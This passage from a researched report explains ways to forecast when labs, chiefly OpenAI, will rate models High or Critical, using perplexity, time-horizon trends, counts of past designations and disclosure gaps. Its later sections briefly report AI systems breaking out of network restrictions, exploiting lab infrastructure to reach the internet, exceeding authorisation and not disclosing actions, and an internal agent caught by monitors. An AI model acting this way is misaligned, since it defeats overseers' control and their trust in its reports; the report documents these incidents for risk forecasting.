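The other series is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

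OpenAI's chief scientist argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The company calculates it on its own code, which it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models scored below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics.

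Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. A forecaster who followed only perplexity would have seen little change in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI first treated models as High in biology. The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, whose Codex version was OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspected that the shape of the graph was partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

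### Where does the threshold lie?

OpenAI did not define its Critical threshold in hours, index points or perplexity, so a forecaster has to guess where it lies on those scales. AISI says its data do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

The lab's past ratings give a rough lower limit for the threshold. OpenAI said on 9 July that GPT-5.6 did not reach Critical, so by its judgement the threshold lay above that model's level, but the rating doesn't show how far above.

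A forecaster can also estimate how long a human expert would take to do the work that defines the threshold. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. If an expert needs 16 hours to build a working exploit for a hardened system, the horizon must double twice to reach the threshold, or 3.3 times if the expert needs 40 hours.

Where the threshold falls on the trend also depends heavily on the required success rate. An attacker can run a model many times and needs only one attempt to work. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. On METR's curve with β at 1, the 10% horizon is nine times the 50% horizon, so two forecasters who agree about the task could place the threshold more than three doublings apart if one requires 50% success and the other 10%. Repeated attempts help less than this if a model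 fails at some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is easier to compare with a trend because it concerns how much AI speeds up the lab's progress. Naam describes it as a doubling of the pace. METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes a doubling, so it can be hard to tell whether even a numerical threshold has been crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had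 already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

OpenAI wants labs to agree on limits stated partly in perplexity, and to have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each one. A forecaster would then know exactly where a limit lay and would only have to predict when a model would reach it. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date. Scores from different labs are also hard to compare because the labs train on different data and split text into tokens differently.

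Knowing a perplexity limit would still not tell us what a model at that limit can do. Pachocki wrote that it would have been hard for anyone to predict which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, put it more strongly: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

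### The doublings calculation

A forecaster can still turn a guess about the threshold into a probability. If the threshold is h doublings above the best measured model and the doubling time is D months, a steady trend will cross it in h × D months.

The period from 10 July to 31 December 2026 is 5.7 months. The crossing happens within it if h is at most 5.7 / D, which is 1.2 doublings when D is 4.7 months and 0.7 doublings when D is 8 months.

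Since nobody knows h, the forecaster should give it a range of values. Suppose that h follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. That is a fairly wide spread, because 1.5 doublings make a task 2.8 times as long. If m is the mean of the distribution, the chance of crossing in time is

Φ((5.7 / D − m) / 1.5)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a mean of 1 and D at 4.7, the number in brackets is 0.14 and the probability is 56%.

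The table gives results for three means and three doubling times. The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months come from AISI, and 3 months represents a faster trend that might have started with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The means are assumptions, as nobody has measured them.

| Assumed mean of h | D = 3 months | D = 4.7 months | D = 8 months | Threshold already crossed on 10 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
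| 1 doubling | 73% | 56% | 42% | 25% |
| 2 doublings | 47% | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| 3 doublings | 23% | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The forecast depends more on where the threshold is than on how fast the trend rises. Lengthening the doubling time from 4.7 to 8 months lowers the probability of crossing from 56% to 42% if the threshold is, on average, one doubling away. Raising that average from one doubling to three, at the 4.7-month doubling time, lowers the probability from 56% to 12%. If the current horizon is four hours, those distances put the threshold at eight hours and 32 hours, and the framework's wording fits either. It therefore makes sense to spend more time locating the threshold than refining the doubling time.

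The last column comes from the part of the bell curve below zero. A negative h means the best measured model has already passed the threshold, so a crossing has happened even if no lab has announced it. With a mean of 1, this part accounts for 25 of the 56 percentage points. A forecaster who fully trusted OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 did not reach Critical could remove it and rescale the rest, which would lower the estimate from 56% to 41%. Keeping some of it makes sense if the lab's tests might have missed something.

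The standard deviation is also a guess, and a small one can make a forecast much too confident. With a mean of 3 and D at 4.7, reducing the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.5 lowers the chance of crossing by December from 12% to well under 1%, but few people could justify placing Critical that precisely.

OpenAI announced on 1 September, 1.7 months after the forecast date, that Astra met the threshold. The trend doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have risen by less than 0.4 of a doubling in that time. Either the threshold was close to the public models' level or Astra was well ahead of the trend, and the announcement alone doesn't show which. The calculation gives the chance of a crossing, so a forecast of a designation also has to allow for the delay before the lab announces it.

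### Objections to using the trend

When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test gives only a minimum for its current horizon, so the threshold may be closer than it looks. AISI says that its token cap also understates what models can do. Both errors make the threshold look too far away, so a forecaster can shift the mean of h down and widen the spread.

Harder tests also help, because they show differences between models that the shorter tasks no longer pick up. AISI runs cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on small company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. These results are hard to convert into hours. The ranges also have no defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network, so completing one is easier than beating a hardened target.

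Trends can also change speed. Over three months, AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7, and the next models did better than either figure predicted. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up and attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI in research, though it called that number very uncertain. It also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look bigger. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup. If AI is speeding up its own development, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and forecasts that assume a steady trend will give dates that are too late.

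Over a few months, a change in the doubling time has a limited effect. Shortening it from 4.7 months to 3 raises the July forecast from 56% to 73% if the mean of h is 1, and from 12% to 23% if it is 3. Jumps between models matter more for a short forecast because capability rises in steps, when a lab finishes a new model. Published series also miss models that labs have not released. Forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when its internal models are included. A forecaster who expects a new flagship before the deadline should therefore allow for a jump of a doubling or more, even if the average trend is slow.

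Naam objects that benchmark skill is a poor guide to real work. He calculates from the companies' own data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizon that forecasters infer from the ECI is 33 times OpenAI's figure. If a threshold concerns real research work, closing that gap would take five more doublings, or about two years at 4.7 months each. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies, so the forecast's growth rate may be wrong as well as its starting point.

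His argument is strongest for self-improvement, where OpenAI's threshold concerns research that people have to judge. METR's November tasks support this, since its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The argument is weaker for cybersecurity because an exploit either works or it doesn't, so the benchmark resembles the real task more closely. OpenAI's decision on Astra, less than two months after it rated GPT-5.6 below Critical, also fits the view that cyber benchmarks were not far ahead of practice. This evidence doesn't show how much harm a model would cause, which also depends on defenders and on who has access. But a designation depends on capability and doesn't require harm to have occurred.

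In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection, that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Doubling from one minute to two may be a very different gain from doubling from one day to two. He is probably right, but the calculation requires only that the measured series moves predictably and that the threshold corresponds to some point on it. The objection matters more when a forecaster chooses h, because nobody has a good sense of how much one more doubling adds to a model's ability to attack a hardened system.

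### Why biology has no comparable trend

Time horizons work for software because a computer can run a task hundreds of times and check the result. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices create a known threat. To measure that directly, researchers have to compare people with and without AI help, and wait while both groups work in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group had the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. The AI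 group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on completing the process. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people would have finished instead of five, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

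AISI's finding on planning is more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than those using only the internet. The two results can both be true, since a person can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. A trend based on written plans would probably rise much faster than one based on laboratory work, and High in biology depends on both.

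Measuring a trend would require several trials with similar participants and tasks but successive generations of models. Each trial takes months, and by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs, labs had already replaced the models they tested. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The Critical level is even harder to measure because it concerns experts creating novel threats. Researchers cannot safely run that experiment, so they have to use harmless substitutes, written questions and expert opinion. A forecaster therefore has no measured doubling time for biology, and has to rely more on the lab's ratings and on how often labs have moved up a level.

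## How often have labs moved up a level?

When there is no trend to extend, as in biology, a forecaster can count how often labs have announced a higher level. The forecaster needs a list of announcement dates and has to decide which announcements resemble the event being forecast, but doesn't have to guess where a threshold lies.

### The moves so far

A lab moves up a level when it first designates a model at a higher level in some category. The record for OpenAI starts in April 2025, with version 2 of its framework. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the first card under that version, reported that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. OpenAI has moved up four times since then.

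| Date | Lab and model | Category | Move | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | ASL-2 to ASL-3 | Yes |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Biological and chemical | Below High to High | Yes |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Possibly at the first critical capability level | Yes |
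| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Below High to High | Yes |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity | High to Critical | No |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High to High | No |

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards. The company required ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind rows are for comparison and are not full histories of the labs' announcements, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate.

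Some of the dates for OpenAI are judgement calls. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent", so the move to High came with the agent, which was released three weeks earlier. For Astra, the table uses the designation on 1 September instead of the "cannot rule out" statement on 7 August. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI did not specify in the earlier statement which of the threshold's two tests Astra might meet.

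The date for self-improvement is the least certain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the model launched on 17 November, but OpenAI described it only as the first High model it was deploying externally. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said in a poll that they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That is very close to the wording of the High threshold. Infobae does not date the poll, so the poll doesn't show whether an internal model reached High before November.

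### From waiting times to a probability

A wait is the time a category spends at one level before a lab moves it to the next, and some waits have not ended. The table shows how long each wait at OpenAI had lasted by 10 July 2026, when the forecaster in the running case was working, and by 4 December 2026.

| Wait | Months by 10 July | Months by 4 December | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, for High | 3.1 | 3.1 | High on 17 July 2025 |
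| Cybersecurity, for High | 9.7 | 9.7 | High on 5 February 2026 |
| Self-improvement, for High | 14.8 | 19.1 | High on 17 November 2026 |
| Biology, for Critical | 11.8 | 16.6 | Still waiting |
| Cybersecurity, for Critical | 5.2 | 6.9 | Critical on 1 September 2026 |
| Self-improvement, for Critical | Not started | 0.6 | Still waiting |

A category-month is one month that one category spends waiting to move up a level. By 10 July, there had been two moves to High in about 28 category-months of waiting, and no moves to Critical in 17.

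An estimate of how often labs move up a level has to include unfinished waits. The two finished waits for High averaged 6.4 months, and a forecaster who used only those would put the chance of a move in the next 5.7 months at 59%. But self-improvement had already gone 14.8 months without a move, and leaving it out makes moves look much more frequent than they were.

To turn the count into a forecast, suppose that moves arrive at a constant rate of r per category-month. The chance of no move in the next t months is then e^(−rt). Nobody knows r, so the forecaster averages this chance over all plausible values of r, given that k moves occurred in T category-months. The average needs a prior, meaning a set of weights on the values of r before anyone looks at the record. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives the same answer whether the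 forecaster measures time in days or months. The result is

chance of at least one move = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(k + ½)

The prior effectively adds half a move to the record. Without it, a record with no moves would give a probability of zero, even if the lab had published its framework just a week earlier.

From 10 July to 31 December 2026, t is 5.7 months. For the waits for Critical, T / (T + t) is 17 / 22.7, or 0.75. The square root of that, 0.87, is the chance of no move, so the chance of a move is 13%.

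| Waits counted | Moves | Category-months | Chance of a move by 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Critical | 0 | 17 | 13% |
| For High | 2 | 28 | 37% |
| Both | 2 | 45 | 26% |

### Which waits to count

The waits for Critical concern the right level, but 11.8 of their 17 months come from biology. Critical in biology is about novel threats and unaided synthesis, and the gap between it and current models may differ from the gap in cybersecurity. Counting cybersecurity alone would leave 5.2 months with no move and give a probability of 31%, more than twice the estimate from all 17 months. The forecast rises because it uses less evidence, so the half-move from the prior has a much larger effect.

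The waits for High include actual moves by the same company under the same procedure. But both moves before July were precautionary, and precaution has less serious consequences at High than at Critical, where it can force OpenAI to halt development. The company therefore has more reason to wait for firm evidence before declaring Critical, and with Astra it took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a designation. This suggests that 37% was too high a rate for Critical, though OpenAI did make the move.

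Pooling both kinds of wait gives 26%, a reasonable starting point because it uses all of OpenAI's moves and all of its months without one. But it assumes that a move to High and a move to Critical are equally likely in any month, which there is no reason to believe. The figure is a compromise between two imperfect comparisons and could easily be wrong by ten points in either direction.

Counting other labs' moves would give a longer list, but would add less information than the number of extra moves suggests. The formula assumes that moves are independent, but the three moves in biological and related weapons came within about ten weeks of one another in 2025, at labs that had similar models, ran similar tests and followed each other's announcements. Anthropic's move in May was probably better evidence that OpenAI would soon move up in biology than that labs move up often in general.

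### How little two moves can show

The choice of prior matters a lot when the record is short. Laplace's rule of succession, an older method, adds a whole move instead of half a move. With the same OpenAI data, it raises the forecast based on the waits for Critical from 13% to 25%, but the forecast based on the waits for High only from 37% to 43%.

The rate is also very uncertain. With no moves in 17 months, 90% of the probability falls on rates that imply between almost no chance and a 47% chance of a move by December. With two moves in 28 months, the range is 11% to 68%. These ranges overlap so much that the record cannot show whether moves to Critical are rarer than moves to High. A forecaster could reasonably believe they are rarer because of how the thresholds are worded, but that is a different kind of evidence from the record.

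### A rate that may be rising

OpenAI's first three moves came 6.6 and 6.9 months apart, and the fourth came 2.5 months after the third. Four dates are weak evidence that the moves are speeding up. If four moves fell at random times between April 2025 and 4 December 2026, their average date would be at least as late as the actual average about a fifth of the time.

Still, there are reasons to expect a rising rate, since the capability trends have sped up and labs release models more often. If the rate has been doubling every year, recent months count for more than early ones and the coming months count for more still, so the July forecasts rise from 13% to 19% for the waits for Critical, from 37% to 57% for the waits for High, and from 26% to 40% for both together. Both the yearly doubling and the constant rate are assumptions.

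The rate may also fall, because the categories closest to their thresholds move up first and the remaining ones tend to be harder. By December 2026, cybersecurity had reached the top of the scale. The remaining moves were to Critical in biology, where safe tests are scarce, and to Critical in self-improvement, which requires fully automated research. A rate that includes cybersecurity's quick rise may be too high for both.

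Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed a similar problem in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, from little more than how long people had been trying to build it. He treated each year since 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If the first trial has a 1 in F chance, then after n failures the next has a 1 in (F + n) chance. With F at 300, the chance after 64 failed years is 1 in 364. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

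Davidson's prior is "semi-informative" because the forecaster ignores most details of the case but still picks a sensible first-trial chance, for example by looking at other ambitious technologies. The Jeffreys prior doesn't allow that choice. Applying Davidson's method to the waits for Critical, with months as trials and a first-month chance of 1 in 12, gives a 17% chance by the end of December. A first-month chance of 1 in 24 gives 12%, and 1 in 6 gives 21%. The Jeffreys prior gives 13%, which is within that range, so the two approaches hardly differ in this case. A forecaster of risk levels can rely less on the prior than Davidson did, because there are a few past successes to learn from and he had none.

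He also tried other definitions of a trial, including a fixed increase in research effort or in computing power. Because those inputs were growing fast, the coming years contained many more trials than past ones, and his estimates rose. The same idea could apply to OpenAI. In October 2026, each of its researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of AI agents per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Counting an agent's working day as a trial would go too far, though. It would place almost all the trials so far in the last few months and give very little weight to the uneventful months before that, even though the agents' work is not equivalent to the researchers' own. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and described developing ideas together with OpenAI's coding assistant only for GPT-6.2 Astra.

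A more serious problem is that both methods assume a constant unknown rate, so each month without a move lowers the forecast for the next. But if capability climbs steadily towards a fixed threshold, each of those months brings the move closer, and seventeen months without a Critical designation would not be reassuring. The count is most useful for events whose approach nobody can observe, and in cybersecurity people could observe a good deal.

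### Cards or months

A forecaster could count system cards instead of months, so that the forecast reflects changes in how often a lab releases models. Labs usually announce new levels when they release models, so a month without a release offers little opportunity for a move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has published ten cards without a Critical rating and expects to publish four more before the deadline. The equivalent calculation for cards gives a 15% chance that at least one will be Critical. If the lab speeds up and publishes eight, the chance is 25%.

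Cards are harder to count than months, however. The o3 and o4-mini card has two addenda, one for the programming agent Codex and one for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings also appeared in an addendum. It is unclear whether an addendum counts as a new opportunity to move up a level or as part of an earlier one. Ratings can also appear outside a card. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in a blog post and promised to publish the system card at launch.

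Counting repeat ratings as separate moves causes a larger error. In November, OpenAI raised the rating of its specialised security model from High to Critical with the release of GPT-6 Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. The rating was new for that product line, but OpenAI had already moved the cybersecurity category to Critical in September. Counting the Critical ratings of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Cyber as four moves instead of one would raise the forecast probability of a new Critical designation in another category over the next 12.9 months from 47% to 85%.

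### Biology at Critical by the end of 2027

On 4 December 2026, it was still an open question whether OpenAI would designate a model Critical in biology by 31 December 2027. The estimated probability depends on which past waits are counted. The wait for Critical in biology had lasted 16.6 months with no move, which gives 25%. All the waits for Critical together had lasted 24.1 months with one move, which gives the 47% above. Adding the waits for High makes four moves in 56 months and gives 61%.

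Most of the gap between 25% and 47% comes from Astra. If OpenAI had not designated it, the 24.1 months would contain no move and the forecast would be 19%. A single cybersecurity announcement therefore adds 28 points to a forecast about biology, which is too much. The announcement does show that OpenAI is willing to use its top risk level and then release a model at that level, and nobody could be sure of either before September. But it shows very little about whether a model can help an expert design a novel pathogen.

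The dates affect the forecast much less. Moving GPT-6.2 Astra's designation to 7 August would raise the forecast from 47% to 48%. If an internal model had reached High in self-improvement three months before Astra, and OpenAI had announced it then, the forecast would be 44%.

The base rate for biology seems closer to 25% than 47%. The main reason to go higher is that OpenAI's first move in biology was precautionary, and the company might again be unable to rule out a level. The count also leaves out OpenAI's statement in November that it was beginning to prepare for Critical in biology, which belongs with the evidence from ratings.

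### When the rules change

The formula assumes that a level means the same thing throughout the record. When a lab rewrites its framework, moves between levels before and after the change may not be comparable.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework removed the "low" and "medium" levels, so moves between them no longer appear in the record. The revision also split the old "model autonomy" category, making self-improvement a category with its own thresholds and leaving long-range autonomy and self-replication as subjects of research. It dropped persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, because OpenAI judged that it did not meet the definition of severe harm.

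The July forecast depends on whether the record starts at this break. The 2023 framework also had a High level, and OpenAI announced no High designation in the 16 months before replacing that framework. Counting those months for the three categories that roughly continued adds 48 category-months without a High designation and lowers the forecast based on waits for High from 37% to 17%. Counting persuasion as well lowers it to 14%. Starting in 2025 is easier to defend because the thresholds have the same wording throughout. But OpenAI dropped persuasion after announcing no High designation in it, and dropping categories without designations makes the rate in the remaining ones look higher.

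OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework that it had no models at Critical and expected to update the framework again before it had one. A forecaster who took this literally in July 2026 might have seen no new framework and lowered the chance of a Critical designation that year. OpenAI then designated Astra Critical under the old thresholds, so a lab's stated plans for its framework are a poor guide to the order of events.

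Anthropic's record is hard to extend because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. In 2025 it moved to a set of safeguards, ASL-3, but its current biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, are defined by capabilities. A forecaster would have to decide whether a future CB-2 finding is the next step on the same scale. Google DeepMind's new "tracked capability levels" create a similar problem, because adding lower levels gives a lab more opportunities to move up even if its models are no different.

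For the biology question, a new OpenAI framework before the end of 2027 could raise the Critical threshold, lower it, or replace the level with something that has no clear equivalent. The formula doesn't account for this, but a forecaster can adjust for it by estimating how likely a rewrite is and how the question's judge would treat one. If there is a 30% chance of a rewrite that makes a Critical designation in biology half as likely as under the old rules, a 25% forecast falls to about 21%. This changes the forecast less than the choice between using biology's own wait and using all the waits for Critical.

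## How far can a published rating lag behind what a lab's models can do?

A list of past designations shows when labs announced a level, while a capability trend estimates when a model will be able to do what a threshold describes. The difference between the two is the disclosure gap. A lab may announce a crossing weeks late, announce a level that no model has reached, or say nothing about a level that a model has reached. A forecaster who starts from a trend has to correct for this gap.

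### From training to announcement

A model acquires a capability during training, before anyone has measured it, so interrupting training delays the crossing itself. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

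The lab then needs tests hard enough to measure what the model can do. OpenAI retired both automated tests it had used to assess High in cybersecurity because its models had saturated them, and a lab that is still building replacements may not notice a crossing. A pause can also stop testing. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most powerful models after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September. Cyber tests need tools, so during such a pause a lab could have a model that meets the threshold and be unable to show it. Accidents can shorten the lag by revealing abilities that nobody was testing for. In the Hugging Face case, the models found flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure and used them to reach the internet.

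Once results are in, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for more study, which adds weeks, or interpret a vague threshold narrowly, which can end the review without a higher rating. A lab willing to raise its rating when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the threshold moves faster because it doesn't need to wait for proof.

Labs usually publish a level when they release a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, on 5 November 2026 and rated it Critical the same day. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had begun releasing fixes. OpenAI had therefore been using the model internally for some time before it published a rating.

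### The tests behind the Astra designation

On 7 August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. At the same time, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing.

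ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards marks for each step towards a working exploit. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company distrusted this score because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a version with 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

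Four other tests compared the same two models. Sandbox Bench has 22 targets that resemble software in OpenAI's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws in them were unknown to the software's makers. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how a program functions without its source code. Irregular, the outside security firm, ran FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks.

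| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench, targets broken | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench, solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |

These results show a large improvement over the July model, but they don't show that Astra met a threshold about hardened systems. For that, OpenAI relied mainly on its own security experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra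 to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular's findings were less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra left most of the medium and hard FrontierCyber challenges unsolved, solved none of the seven hardest, and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The framework refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described success against two. A company that wanted to keep Astra at High could have made a case for it. OpenAI's own tests may have gone better because it ran Astra at a setting called "Ultra", with up to 64 copies working together, which is closer to the limit of what the model can do.

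### How long the gap was

OpenAI designated Astra Critical 25 days after it first said it could not rule out that level, and released the model two days later, on 3 September. The browser and operating-system attacks took Astra about 53 hours in total, so the model's running time accounts for little of the delay. OpenAI also had to build the new benchmark, check the results and strengthen its safeguards.

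The safeguards probably affected when OpenAI declared the rating. On 1 September, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. A Critical rating halts development until the company has specified safeguards, so a lab has a reason to declare the level only when they are ready. OpenAI hasn't said that it waited, and the tests may have finished at about the same time as the safeguards.

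OpenAI has not said when a version of Astra first met the threshold, so the date of the crossing is unknown. The evaluations that raised concern took place in the first days of August. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* reports, citing The Information, that before the company's August statement the model was in testing and chief executive Sam Altman had demonstrated it to politicians in Washington. The training data ended by about June, since the flaws in the new benchmark were all disclosed after that. A version that met the threshold could therefore have existed on 10 July, when the forecaster in the running case was working. The version OpenAI had in early August may instead have fallen short, with further training taking a later one over the threshold. The gap between crossing and disclosure could have been a few days or two months.

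If Astra already had the capability in July, the only uncertainty for someone forecasting then was whether OpenAI would recognise and announce it within the next 5.7 months. The forecaster could not tell from OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 whether Astra had it.

### Models that never get a public card

A lab can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do and did not always disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying model for future versions.

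None of these reports gives a risk level. The model was shelved because of its behaviour, so the decision is not evidence that it had crossed a new threshold. But the decision also removed the occasion when the public would have learned the model's risk level. OpenAI's later product announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips the shelved model. It compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released.

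OpenAI announced on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold in self-improvement. If GPT-6.1 Astra had already met it, which nobody outside OpenAI knows, shelving that model would have added 17 to 47 days to the disclosure gap, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released it. Shelving is more likely to delay a designation than to cancel it, because a lab that shelves one capable model usually trains another. For a forecast with a near deadline, though, a delay has the same effect as a cancellation.

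Some models are never meant for release. The agent that got around the network restrictions on 20 September was an internal research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public learned of it from OpenAI's account of the incident. Mint reports that monitors flagged its behaviour after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An account like this describes what a model did on one occasion but gives little evidence of where the model stands against any threshold.

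Labs have much to gain from using strong models internally. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents consumed more than $600 worth of computing a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Before letting staff use Astra widely as a coding agent, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass and a period of restricted access. These rules limit the danger of an unreleased model, but they don't oblige the company to disclose the model's risk level. The gap between published ratings and actual capabilities is probably widest in self-improvement, where a model can be most useful to a lab without being released.

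### Tests that understate ability

Even a lab that tries to rate its models correctly can get it wrong, because tests tend to show less than a model can do. One reason is that testers may stop too early. Astra's browser attack took 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure.

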